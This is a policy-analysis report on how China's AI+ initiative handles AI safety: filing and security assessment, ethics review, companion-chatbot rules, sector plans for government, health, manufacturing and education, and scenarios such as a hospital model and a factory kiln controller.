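- Applications, such as AI smartphones.
- AI used for security, including automated security testing by agents.
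- Infrastructure, including a measure of how autonomously AI writes code.

The fourth category, like the public-security passage in the AI+ opinions, is about using AI for security rather than making AI safe. Voluntary sign-up probably also affects the results, since companies that expect to do badly can stay away. But a certificate is useful in marketing, so the programme may well attract companies that would ignore an academic test.

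Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is closer to what item 14 seems to call for, because it tracks models over time in four risk areas. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an earlier edition, reports that the highest Risk Index recorded so far had risen over the previous year in all four areas, by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

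Despite these record highs, indices differed greatly between developers. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low indices, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early and then declined. The companies behind all three Chinese families helped draft the national standard, so they knew how to test for forbidden content, but their models' indices still spiked.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. The increase was far larger than in the earlier edition, though changes in the tests between versions could explain part of it. In May, Concordia AI had reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.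 Risk can rise even as safeguards improve, because a more capable model can do more damage when its safeguards fail.

Crossing the threshold has no legal consequence, but some developers seem to be responding voluntarily. Concordia AI reported in the autumn on a staged release of GLM-5.3 and on measures for Kimi, Moonshot's model family, to curb cyberattacks. Still, no regulator has to read the results before a developer puts a model's weights online.

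China's standards let developers commission outside assessments and provide for outside testing of open models, as The Straits Times notes, but developers can decline. Sheehan and Singer judged in late 2025 that China lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks, although the Framework had called for a safety assessment system. Since then, Concordia AI and CAICT have expanded their testing, but neither can stop a developer from releasing a model.

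### A hospital adapts a model for its own doctors

A hospital might download an open-weight model, retrain it on old patient records and run it on its own servers. Doctors would use it to suggest diagnoses, and patients would have no access to it. One might expect the strictest assessment to apply, because the hospital has changed the model's weights and uses it for decisions that could lead to deaths.

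The hospital probably needs neither a filing nor a registration. Under Article 2, the Interim Measures apply only to services for the public and exclude research and internal applications, as the law firm Han Kun (2023) explained. Zhu and Lü also conclude that a question-and-answer tool open only to employees, in a closed internal environment, falls outside the Measures in principle. How much the hospital retrained the model would matter only if it offered a service to the public.

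The national standard doesn't help much either. It calls for protection suited to the level of risk in medical information services and lists gross inaccuracy among its 31 risks, but it defines a generative AI service as one that provides content to the public. The hospital could use the standard's test methods voluntarily, but it would need only about 40 questions on accuracy and usefulness, and a model could fail all of them and still pass the overall assessment.

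The original developer may have filed a public chatbot based on the same model. The hospital would learn little from that filing, because the developer tested a different product, possibly with filters that the hospital never installed. Retraining can also weaken a model's safeguards or make it worse at tasks that the new data doesn't cover.

The other two kinds of assessment are optional in practice. The hospital would be wise to carry out a capability assessment, for example by comparing the model's suggestions with confirmed diagnoses, but item 7 does not require one. Item 14 should cover the hospital's system too, but nobody is assigned to assess it.

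The hospital must still have a lawful basis for training on medical records, which are sensitive personal information, and must protect them from leaks. The Ministry of Public Security can inspect the hospital as a network operator and a handler of personal data. These rules protect patients' privacy, but checking compliance with them would not reveal that the model misses one kind of tumour. Medical-device law or health-ministry rules may require a clinical check, but those requirements are separate from the CAC's filing system.

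Small changes to the arrangement would lead to a different answer:

- If the hospital let patients question the same model through an app, it would be serving the public. Because it runs a retrained model of its own, it would probably need a full filing.
- If the app instead connected directly to a model that another company had filed, the hospital would probably need only a registration.
- If a doctor copied the model's text into a patient's report, the patient would read AI-generated content, but the doctor would still be the user. This probably counts as internal use.
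- If a supplier sold the system to 500 hospitals for use by their staff, thousands of doctors would depend on it. Whether they count as "the public" is unclear, since each hospital's system could still be closed.

As a result, a chatbot that gives general advice about colds faces a bank of 2,000 questions, while a system that influences cancer diagnoses may face none from the CAC. This makes sense for a regime designed around influence on public opinion, but much less sense as a way to protect patients.

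There are reasonable arguments for the exemption. Doctors are trained to notice bad advice, and the hospital is responsible for their work. Checking every internal tool in China would overwhelm the CAC, which has no special knowledge of medicine. The regulators seem to have chosen this gap deliberately. Han Kun presents the narrower scope as one of the improvements they made to their April 2023 draft, and finds the final text more tolerant of immature services and more favourable to innovation.

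But they made that choice two years before the AI+ opinions, when far fewer organisations ran their own models. Much of what the State Council now promotes takes place inside organisations, including factory control, laboratory research and office work by agents. An internal agent that can change a production line or delete records is outside the filing system for the same reason as the hospital's model. The argument about trained staff is also weaker for agents, because an agent may act before anybody checks its output.

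A health authority could require each hospital to test its own adapted version of a model on past cases before doctors rely on it, and to repeat the test after every update. Extending the CAC's question banks to hospitals would not be a good alternative, since most of the questions concern politics and discrimination.

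## Ethics rules and legislation

In item 13, the State Council asked for better codes of ethics and for legislation on the "healthy development" of AI. Ministries have since issued rules on ethics review and on companion chatbots, and the national legislature has added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. China still has no general AI law, although officials repeatedly promised in 2026 to speed up work on one.

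### From ethical norms to ethics committees

China had codes of ethics for AI well before the AI+ opinions. In September 2021 a national expert committee on AI governance published ethical norms for new-generation AI, with six basic requirements, including fairness and privacy, and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. The norms offered guidance. The general ethics review measures of 2023 added a review procedure and require organisations that work in life sciences, medicine or AI to set up an ethics committee if their research touches ethically sensitive areas.

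MIIT posted draft measures specifically for AI on 7 August 2025, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The State Council published the AI+ opinions almost three weeks later, so item 13 endorsed work that was already under way. MIIT and nine other departments adopted the final measures on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026). The departments published the measures on 2 April with immediate effect, as Han Kun notes, and still call them a trial.

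### How an ethics review works

The measures cover AI research, development and other activities that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. A company that wants to develop a pump that sets a diabetic patient's insulin dose by itself would clearly need a review. Based on the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), it would work like this:

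1. The project leader applies to the company's ethics committee. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, test methods and expected users, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan.
2. At least five committee members meet. The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Outside advisers may give opinions but not vote.
3. The members consider whether the benefits justify the risks, whether the system is fair, whether users can control it, how well the company explains it, whether logs make it traceable, and how it protects privacy.
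4. Within 30 days, the committee approves the project, asks for changes or rejects it. The project leader has three working days to appeal.
5. Because the pump makes its own decisions and could harm a patient, the company must also ask the provincial authorities for a re-examination by outside experts, who have another 30 days.
6. The committee makes the final decision and normally checks the project again at least every six months. For projects that do not need outside experts, the usual maximum is 12 months.

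If a project carries no more risk than everyday life, two members can review it under a simplified procedure. Outside experts must re-examine three kinds of project:

- Human–machine integration systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.
- Models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people.
- Highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health.

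A company without a suitable committee can pay a service centre to do the review. The same centre may not also re-examine the project, a sensible rule that the departments added after the draft. But a company with its own committee chooses and funds the people who judge its products. Under the measures, the committee is supposed to work independently, which is difficult when the members' employer would lose a major product if they rejected it.

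The measures contain no fines of their own, and the authorities are to punish breaches under the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and scientific and technological progress, among others. If the company leaked patients' records, the breach would clearly fall under one of these laws. The penalty for skipping the review is harder to predict because it depends on what those laws provide. The committee can suspend or end a project if the risks change.

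The draft required only organisations with the "necessary prerequisites" to set up committees, but the departments removed this condition. A company with low-risk projects may still be exempt, because the final article refers back to the 2023 measures, which require a committee only for work in sensitive areas. Concordia AI and Geopolitechs, however, both describe committees as compulsory for AI developers.

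The other change weakens the review. The draft called for applicants to assess risks from the "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of their technology, while Geopolitechs' translation of the final text mentions only its expected application. The difference is probably too large to be explained by translation. Committees can still ask how a model might be misused, but applicants are no longer clearly required to assess this.

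In May 2026 MIIT began testing the ethics review system through a pilot programme in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI, citing algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence among the risks (Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026)). According to Concordia AI, CAICT and another standards institute also plan standards for risk assessment and for reviewers' skills. Without such standards, two committees could easily reach different decisions on the same product.

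### Ethics review compared with security assessment

An ethics review examines a project, ideally before work begins. The developer's own committee usually decides the outcome, weighing benefits against risks. The CAC or its local office decides the outcome of a security assessment, which is mostly about content. A chatbot that never produces forbidden content could pass the security assessment but fail the ethics review if it were designed to keep lonely people talking all night.

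Public chatbots that can influence opinion are on the list for re-examination by outside experts, and the CAC also checks them. If a filing or licensing procedure already includes compliance with ethical requirements, the developer may not need the outside experts. Re-examination therefore probably matters most for systems that the CAC does not check, such as an autonomous control system inside a chemical plant.

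Ethics review also partly closes the filing gap for a hospital that retrains a model for its own doctors. The 2023 measures cover research that uses people's personal data, and the 2026 measures cover risks to health. The review might not need outside experts, because a doctor makes the final decision. The ethics committee would look at how the hospital plans to test the model, but the measures set no minimum accuracy.

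Geopolitechs compares this continuing supervision to the regulation of medicines and medical research. The comparison with research is fair, since research hospitals also rely on ethics committees, but likening it to medicine regulation is too generous because a drug company cannot approve its own drug.

### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, and the changes took effect in January 2026. Under the new Article 20, the state supports AI research, data and computing power, and promotes the use of AI in cybersecurity. It also improves ethical norms and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision.

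AI Safety in China describes the article as a policy signal that creates no new duties for developers. The article is in the chapter on support and promotion, which sets out what the state will do, and it does not directly address specific risks such as the misuse of AI for cyberattacks.

This reading is convincing, but Article 20 might still help regulators. It puts AI risk monitoring into national law, which could give a department the legal grounds it needs to impose new obligations. It is unclear whether such a general sentence would be enough to support a specific duty.

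### Plans for a general AI law

The State Council first announced in 2023 that it would work towards an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). Officials returned to the subject several times in 2026:

- In March, Zhao Leji, who chairs the legislature's Standing Committee, said it would step up research on AI-related legislation (MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026)).
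- Three days later, Justice Minister He Rong promised faster research on AI legislation that would ensure both development and security (Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026)).
- In May, the State Council put faster progress on comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda for the year (MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026)). At a State Council press conference, Vice-Minister of Justice Wu Zeng called it legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, the same phrase as in item 13.
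- In August, Foreign Ministry official Sun Xiaobo told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times.

Most of these promises are about research, which suggests a bill is still some way off. On 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, but none on AI (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). In the same session it ratified the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, although China did not yet have a general AI law.

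Supporters of a single law argue that the present rules overlap. In a Science article, legal scholars and staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek called for simpler and more consistent rules, possibly through a consolidated law, according to AI Safety in China. A national law could also set much higher fines and bind the state, which ministries find difficult to do. Legal scholars at Nanjing University published a draft in April 2026 that would ban large-scale unlawful surveillance, limit the government's use of AI and give rights to people affected by it. A draft from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would license high-risk applications and protect whistleblowers, according to an earlier issue of AI Safety in China. These are experts' proposals, and the government may not adopt any of them.

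Opponents of a single AI law think it would be too rigid. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that conditions were "not ripe" and that a systematic AI law was "not advisable", according to Concordia AI. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), the legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin prefer to start with sector-specific rules, because risks differ by sector, and pass a comprehensive law once conditions allow. They would give the rules on filing and security assessment higher legal status when appropriate. But they also say the priority now should be removing barriers to AI development, so a law on "healthy development" could mainly promote AI.

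The argument about rigidity is partly right, because a detailed law written in 2023 would mostly have been about chatbots, and agents would have made parts of it out of date within three years. The Nanjing scholars tried to avoid this with a "basic law" of only 13 pages, which leaves the details to later rules. Their version would be easier to keep current, but companies would still have to follow many separate ministry rules. The case for a law is strongest for measures that ministries lack the power to take, such as imposing large fines and limiting the state.

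### Companion chatbots

On 27 December 2025, four months after the State Council encouraged companion apps in its AI+ opinions, the CAC published draft rules limiting these apps and other human-like interactive services. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the draft a significant expansion of Chinese AI regulation, from controlling content towards addressing psychological harms such as addiction. The CAC issued the final rules on 10 April 2026 jointly with MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security, the market regulator and the NDRC, which also coordinates the adoption of AI. The rules took effect on 15 July.

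| Subject | Draft | Final rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Any human-like service with emotional interaction | Only continuous emotional interaction | Looser |
| Expansion into new uses | Encouraged if the provider has fully demonstrated safety and reliability | Encouraged in an orderly way, with childcare added | Looser |
| Users who threaten suicide | A person takes over the chat, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider offers help or intervenes in another way, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact | Looser |
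| Elderly users | No simulation of their relatives | Clear risk warnings and prompt help | Looser |
| Training on users' chats | Separate consent for all chats | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information | Looser |
| Serious safety risks | Provider acts, keeps records and reports to the authorities | Provider acts and keeps records | Looser |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Possible with a guardian's consent | Banned | Stricter |
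| Other companion services for minors | Guardian's consent at any age under 18 | Guardian's consent under 14 | Looser for older teenagers |
| Flattery that causes dependence | No specific rule | Banned | Stricter |
| Fines in the rules themselves | None | Up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if someone's life or health suffers | Stricter |

Regulators tightened the rules most where they had little reason to promote the product. Few officials would want to defend virtual romantic partners for 15-year-olds, and the CAC proposed a similar ban in separate draft rules on digital humans, according to Reuters' *China moves to regulate digital humans, bans addictive services for children* (2026). But not every protection for teenagers became stronger, since a 16-year-old can now use a chatbot for emotional support without a parent's consent, as long as it doesn't play a partner or relative.

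The regulators loosened the draft's rules for elderly people. The draft would have stopped a company from selling an 80-year-old widow a chatbot that imitates her absent son. Such a product might comfort her, but it could also make her easier to deceive. The final rules drop the ban and encourage AI companionship for elderly people, in keeping with the AI+ opinions. They still forbid psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions.

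Concordia AI thinks the regulators removed some of the other requirements because companies could not easily meet them at scale. This is plausible, since a popular app would need trained staff at all hours to take over conversations about suicide. But a trained person may be the best protection a suicidal user can get, and a company might now try to comply with an automatic message and a call to the emergency contact. Dropping the duty to report serious risks is harder to justify, since reporting takes little effort and helps regulators notice problems that several apps share.

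The fines are small for a large company, and an order to suspend the service would do much more damage. Providers must also carry out a security assessment at launch and set up an ethics review system. Some may need outside experts if officials decide that a companion app is a "human–machine integration" system, a term the ethics measures do not define.

In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin criticise the rules for identifying vulnerable people by a single standard and propose adding mental condition. Under the present rules, an adult with severe depression gets the general protections but no special mode. The narrower scope also makes it unclear how the rules apply to general-purpose chatbots. A work assistant is outside the rules as long as it involves no continuous emotional interaction, but some users will still confide in it every night.

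Chinese regulators may tend to publish a strict draft and relax it after companies object. They had already softened their generative AI rules in this way in 2023, so the softer final text may not be a result of the AI+ initiative, although the NDRC's signature is consistent with that explanation.

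## Safety requirements in plans for government, industry, schools and hospitals

The State Council left most details of AI+ to the ministries, which have since written plans for their own fields. Four important plans, covering government offices, health care, manufacturing and education, appeared between October 2025 and April 2026. The NDRC co-issued all four, while the CAC co-issued only those for government and manufacturing. The plan for government offices sets much more specific safety duties than the plans for manufacturing and education.

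### Large models in government offices

The main text for officials is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which the regulator wrote with the NDRC and posted on 10 October. It lists 13 suggested uses in four groups:

- Services to the public, such as answering questions and filling in forms.
- Social governance, including drone inspections, help with law enforcement and prediction of market risks.
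- Office work, such as drafting documents and sorting incoming requests.
- Decision support, including disaster warnings, emergency response and policy assessment.

The guidelines have no adoption target. After a rush of local DeepSeek deployments earlier in the year, the CAC and NDRC warned officials against "digital formalism", which includes forcing staff to use AI, building redundant systems and chasing new technology for its own sake. This is an instruction to slow down in some cases, and it fits the State Council's "safe, steady, and orderly" wording for government offices.

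The guidelines also limit who may build a system. Provinces and suitable central departments may run large models centrally and offer them to lower offices. Prefecture-level governments, one step down, follow their province's requirements. Counties and lower levels should "in principle" use the models and computing power of the government above them rather than build their own.

The CAC and NDRC wanted to avoid waste and the security risks of "fragmentation". The safety argument for centralisation is convincing, because a county with two IT staff would struggle to protect its own model. But one faulty central model could give the same wrong answer in every county of a province.

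The phrase "in principle" also allows exceptions. In early 2026 Minhang, a district of Shanghai, invited bids for a large-model platform with a budget of 18.47 million yuan. The platform is meant to include safety controls and to manage models from several sources. The tender shows that a local government still wanted its own platform, but it doesn't prove a breach of the guidelines, because those sources could include the city's own models.

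For general uses such as answering questions and drafting documents, departments should choose only market-tested models that have completed a CAC filing. They may train their own models for specialised uses such as law enforcement and market-risk prediction, which is understandable because a general chatbot may have little information about case files. However, this makes the rule on models looser for uses where a mistake could lead to an unjustified investigation.

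The guidelines leave government departments room to limit human review. Departments must keep large models in a "supportive" role, which presumably means that an official makes the decision. When a model serves the public, they must also have a process for reviewing its content, but manual review is only one of the possible measures listed, alongside real-time risk controls and cross-checking by several models. Departments may adopt these "reasonably", so they could probably rely on software to check most answers. The CAC and NDRC also encouraged departments to explore AI agents, which are harder to keep in a supportive role.

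The confidentiality rules are stricter. Departments must keep classified information off the internet and install guardrails that stop staff from entering state secrets, work secrets or sensitive information into unclassified models. They must also guard against models revealing secrets by combining individually harmless facts. These duties apply from the time a department chooses a model until it retires it.

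Before launch, departments must test the algorithms, generated content, functions, configuration, connected data and vulnerabilities, and fix any problems. The CAC and NDRC set no pass mark, deadline or penalty, and described the guidelines as a basic reference. But they reminded departments to obey the binding rules on generative AI, including algorithm filing and security assessment where these apply.

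### TC260's specification for government models

TC260 published a technical specification for government models on 11 September 2025, a month before the guidelines came out. *China TMT* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird, summarises the specification, and the table compares it with the guidelines.

| Subject | CAC and NDRC guidelines | TC260 specification |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Filed models for general uses | Filed models, with licence and integrity checks on open-source ones |
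| Connection to an outside model | Lawful sources | Certificate checks, so that an impostor cannot pose as the model's provider |
| Human control | A "supportive" role for the model | A way for a person to take over manually |
| Records | Logs and regular audits | Logs kept for at least one year |
| Guardrails | Mainly secrecy and harmful content | An appendix on what guardrails must do |
| Tests before launch | Six things to test | An appendix on how to test |

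The specification is not binding, but it has the practical detail that the AI+ opinions lack. An IT department could turn most of it into a checklist.

At least one province seems to have used the specification. Huanqiu's *政务大模型安全测评,永信至诚春秋AI大模型测评「数字风洞」保障AI政务应用全栈数字健康* (2026) describes how the security company Yongxin Zhicheng (永信至诚) tested a provincial government's AI assistant before its launch in 2025. The testers found several risks and helped to fix them, paying particular attention to inaccurate answers and output that went beyond the assistant's authority. The article promotes the company's services and doesn't name the province or give the number of faults, so it is weak evidence of how well such tests work.

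### AI + Manufacturing

Eight bodies led by MIIT formulated the "AI + Manufacturing" opinions in December 2025 to carry out the State Council's plan. According to CSET's translation, they want to achieve the following by 2027:

- Deep use of three to five general-purpose large models in manufacturing.
- 1,000 high-level industrial agents.
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets.
- 500 typical application scenarios.
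- 1,000 benchmark companies for others to copy.

The goals for 2027 also include better safety and security governance, but with no numerical target. This is still an improvement on the AI+ opinions, whose goals did not mention safety.

Two of the 21 main items cover security. In the first, the ministries call for research on protecting industrial models and training data, and for companies to put AI ethics measures into practice. MIIT and its partners did not adopt the final ethics measures until March 2026, so the call to companies was premature. In the second, the ministries promise to "research and formulate" standards for grading, assessment and emergency response, and to write guidelines for reporting AI risks. They also support local authorities in exploring "flexible" governance. These are mostly tasks for regulators, and none has a deadline.

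An appendix advises companies to treat security as an important factor when choosing a model and to consider the model's origin and known flaws. It also advises them to filter inputs and outputs, check their suppliers' security, and try the model out in a real production environment. The ministries only "encourage" regular tests for hallucinations, accuracy and robustness. Companies bear the main responsibility, but the opinions contain no penalties.

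The other appendix covers individual industries, from steel to software. Its mentions of safety are usually about using AI to watch the workplace, for example by monitoring chemical plants or spotting dangerous conduct in food factories. Such systems could prevent accidents, but managers would also need to know how often they miss a danger. The advice to companies suggests measuring missed warnings and false alarms, but sets no acceptable rate for either. The passage on public security in the AI+ opinions also focuses more on using AI for safety than on the safety of AI itself.

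### AI + Education

The State Council attached no caution to AI in schools. The Chinese Ministry of Education and four other bodies partly corrected this in the *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), which the ministry posted on 10 April. The plan sets no percentage targets, but the goal is for deep integration of AI and education to have "basically taken shape" by 2030, with AI teaching at every stage of schooling and safer applications.

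The security duties are in the last of 16 items. The ministries repeat the list of things to secure from item 14 of the AI+ opinions, in the same order, and add several concerns of their own:

- A security review of large models for education, to ensure that content is "positive" and "healthy".
- Standards for assessing the security of educational applications.
- Clearer rules for bringing AI products and devices into schools.
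- Prevention of fraud, academic misconduct, privacy leaks and exam-driven "rat races".

Sector plans can be useful because they can address harms that a general content test would not detect. For example, an AI tutor could give accurate answers and still make competition between pupils worse.

The plan doesn't specify how to test for any of this. It promotes automatic marking, exam supervision, digital records of students and analysis of classroom behaviour. Before using a model to mark essays, a school would be sensible to compare the model's marks with those of several teachers and check for differences between groups of pupils. The ministries don't require such a comparison or set a maximum error rate or penalty.

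It is also unclear who would carry out the security work. Education departments coordinate the plan, and other departments have tasks such as supporting projects and sharing data, but the implementation section gives none of them a specific safety task. The ministries also want to improve assessment and filing, although the CAC did not co-issue the plan.

Universities can collect information about the risks of AI projects without waiting for national standards. On Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表*, a registration form for campus projects, project leaders state whether the base model has a filing, where the system runs, how many people will use it and whether any are minors. They also tick any sensitive uses, such as medicine, psychological counselling and automatic control. The university would need most of these facts to grade a project's risk.

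### Health, energy and transport

The health plan has firmer adoption deadlines than the education plan. The National Health Commission and four other bodies published it on 4 November 2025. By 2027, they want high-quality health datasets and AI diagnostic tools that are accessible nationwide, according to Caixin Global's *China unveils ambitious plan to weave AI into healthcare system* (2025). By 2030, almost all primary-level clinics should have AI assistance with diagnosis and treatment, as Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025) reports. Hospitals in the top two of China's three grades should widely use AI to read scans and support clinical decisions.

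Lin's *Guidelines to Boost 'AI+' in Healthcare and Medical Services* (2025) says safety is among the plan's stated aims. Huanqiu's *促进规范人工智能深度融入健康服务* reports a related goal of basically completing a system of standards for using AI in health care by 2030. That is also the deadline for near-universal use of AI in clinics, so many clinics will probably adopt it before the standards are finished.

Provinces and regions then write their own plans. The Xinjiang Health Commission's *自治区鼓励推动“人工智能+医疗卫生”建设应用发展实施方案（2026-2028年）* aims for large-scale use of diagnostic assistance, image analysis and decision support by 2028. It lists "safe and controllable" development among its guiding principles, repeating the State Council's exact phrase two levels of government down.

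Older health regulation probably protects patients more than the AI+ plan does. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025) explains that the National Medical Products Administration registers medical devices, reviews their technology and monitors them after sale, while the National Health Commission supervises how hospitals use AI. A regulator therefore reviews diagnostic software before a company can sell it as a medical device. A hospital that adapts a model for its own doctors is not selling a product, so the health commission seems more likely to supervise it.

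In energy, the opinions of September 2025 set targets for 2027, but researchers are still working out how to assess the risks. In *基于业务场景的大模型安全风险评估体系研究*, Wei Guanghui and colleagues (2026) propose a method based on a model's security capabilities, the kinds of data it handles, and its role in the business. The team, which included researchers from a Guangdong power institute, tried the method on a large model in the power sector and judged it comprehensive, accurate and feasible. Power companies don't have to use it.

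The manufacturing opinions contain the clearest safety passage on transport, calling for tests and safety assessments of cars with autonomous driving. The ministries want to use pilot programmes to decide which cars may enter the market and drive on public roads. Regulators could refuse a product at that stage, an opportunity that the advice on factory models does not give them.

### The plans side by side

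| Plan | Adoption goals | Main safety duties | Who carries them out | Deadline, test or penalty for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government guidelines, October 2025 | 13 suggested uses, no numbers | Filed models for general uses, content review, secrecy guardrails | Government departments | Tests before launch, but no pass mark, deadline or penalty |
| Health plan, November 2025 | Near-universal AI assistance in primary-level clinics by 2030 | Standards for using AI | Health authorities, with the medical products regulator for devices | Standards basically complete by 2030; device registration is separate |
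| AI + Manufacturing, December 2025 | 1,000 industrial agents and 500 typical scenarios by 2027 | Secure choice of model, filtering, supplier checks | Companies, while regulators write standards | Trial operation; other security tests encouraged; no pass mark or penalty |
| AI + Education, April 2026 | Deep integration by 2030, no percentages | Security review of education models, assessment and filing | Education departments coordinate, with nobody named for safety | General 2030 goal of safer applications; no set test or penalty |

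The lack of tests and deadlines is better evidence of how seriously the ministries take safety than the lack of penalties, because documents of this kind cannot create penalties. The ministries set a 2027 target for the number of industrial agents, so they could also have set a date for finishing the safety standards for those agents.

### Do the ministries use the Framework's grades?

When TC260 introduced its five risk levels in the Framework, it expected regulators to adapt them to their sectors. The plans for government, manufacturing and education do not use the five levels or mention the Framework. They do repeat the phrase "categorized and graded", but for several different things:

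- In government, the CAC and NDRC want departments to grade their data and to develop a graded governance system for large models.
- In manufacturing, the ministries want to grade data, agents and AI security, and remind companies to grade themselves under existing rules on industrial internet security.
- In education, the ministries want graded standards for protecting applications.

A factory could follow all the advice on grading its data and network and still not know how dangerous its model is, because a model trained on unimportant data can do a lot of damage if it controls a furnace.

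The levels may be missing because the Framework is voluntary and version 2.0 was less than a month old when the CAC posted the government guidelines. All four plans also came before TC260's July 2026 draft national standard on grading, so the ministries may have been waiting for it. Timing is a weaker explanation for the education plan, which appeared almost seven months after version 2.0. The ministries could at least have told schools to use the five levels until a standard was ready.

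TC260's draft general guide to AI application security, from January 2026, does use the grades. An organisation first identifies its risks using Framework 2.0 and assigns the application one of the five levels. It then assesses how mature each builder and operator is in managing AI security. No organisation's maturity level may be lower than the application's risk level. If a hospital planned to use a level 4 diagnostic tool, for example, it and its supplier would each need a maturity level of at least 4. If either fell short, it would have to improve or another organisation would have to take over its role.

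This rule would give grades a practical consequence, which they mostly lack under the Framework. It would also support the decision to keep counties from building their own models, since few counties could reach a high maturity level. But the guide is a draft technical document and depends on separate standards for grading and maturity. TC260 plans further guides for individual sectors, so the Framework's grades may still come to apply to hospitals and schools even if the ministries never put them in their AI+ plans.

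### A local office wants a chatbot

Shenzhen's *政务领域人工智能应用场景清单*, a list of government AI uses, includes a service for about 500,000 people involved in labour disputes. It is designed to offer legal advice, example cases and suggested arbitration documents at any hour.

Before launch, the county office would go through roughly these steps:

1. It asks the government above it for a model and computing power, because the CAC and NDRC guidelines discourage counties from building their own.
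2. It checks that the model has a CAC filing, since answering questions is a general use.
3. It works out whether the chatbot needs its own registration. Guangzhou's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a local guide to filing, suggests that it does, although it's less clear whether the county or the province that runs the model should apply.
4. It tests the six things in the guidelines. TC260's specification explains how, and the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's national standard on generative AI has further content tests.
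5. It adds labels, a prominent warning about the chatbot's limits, guardrails for secret information, logs and a way for staff to take over.
6. It decides how to review answers. Staff cannot read every reply from a chatbot that works all night, so the office would probably combine automatic checks with manual review of difficult or sampled cases.

These instructions are fairly complete, and the steps on filing and labelling rest on binding rules. The main gap is accuracy, because no document sets a maximum rate of wrong answers. A worker who got the wrong arbitration deadline from the chatbot could lose the case. The office could write a few hundred questions with known answers, have a labour lawyer mark the chatbot's replies, and delay the launch if it got important ones wrong.

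### A factory lets a model adjust its equipment

A cement company might want a model to adjust a kiln's temperature without asking an operator each time. The manufacturing opinions promote this kind of use and list kiln control among the applications for building materials. The company doesn't offer the model to the public, so it would not need a CAC filing. It would have to look for safety instructions in several other places.

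| Source | What the company should do before launch | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| AI + Manufacturing opinions | Choose a proven and secure model, set performance indicators, carry out a trial in production | None directly |
| Cybersecurity Law and industrial internet measures | Grade its own security, register information, protect its control systems | Binding under the law, but mainly about cyberattacks |
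| AI ethics review measures | Obtain an ethics review, possibly with outside experts, if the project falls within the measures | Applies to developers, with penalties under other laws |
| TC260's draft general guide | Grade the application, test it, plan an emergency stop, name the person responsible | None |

The ethics review may be the strictest of these requirements, because outside experts might have to re-examine a kiln controller that the company develops itself. If the company buys a finished product, the supplier is probably responsible for most of this duty.

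The manufacturing opinions sensibly advise companies to start with business management and product design, and to introduce AI into production in phases. But the trial takes place in the real production environment, and the opinions do not require the model to pass a simulation first, so a mistake could damage the kiln or injure someone.

TC260's draft guide includes tests of whether AI that controls physical devices avoids unplanned collisions and works without violent shaking or frequent freezing. These tests would suit a robot arm much better than a kiln, because a kiln can overheat without moving. The guide's other advice is more useful here. It calls for a manual way to stop the system where people and machines interact, annual retesting, and a return to the planning stage if the system fails its tests after a major change. It also encourages companies to arrange immediate, unconditional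 help for victims of serious accidents, because it can be hard to tell who is at fault when AI causes harm.

The factory thus has less clear instructions than the labour office, although its model could kill someone. Factories already have engineers, alarms and workplace safety rules, and their owners have a strong financial reason not to wreck a kiln. Government offices have less experience with dangerous technology and no competitors to punish their mistakes. These differences help justify the less clear instructions for ordinary equipment failures. They are a weaker justification when a model works well for months and then misjudges an unfamiliar fuel, because the company's existing checks may not cover that kind of failure.

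MIIT could deal with much of the problem by making the trial stricter. For the first few weeks, the model would only suggest temperatures, and an operator would set them and record every dangerous suggestion. The company could then let the model make small changes within fixed limits, with a separate safety system that the model cannot alter.

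## Why adoption targets might crowd out safety

A longer trial would make the cement company's kiln model safer but delay the project. Local officials who wanted to count the project towards this year's total might encourage the company to shorten the trial. The worry about the AI+ plan is that many officials and companies face this kind of choice and will put speed ahead of safety.

### What counts as crowding out

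Crowding out happens when pressure to adopt AI reduces safety work or enforcement below the level it would otherwise have reached. A city can therefore do more safety work than it did last year and still have a crowding-out problem, if it would have done even more without the pressure.

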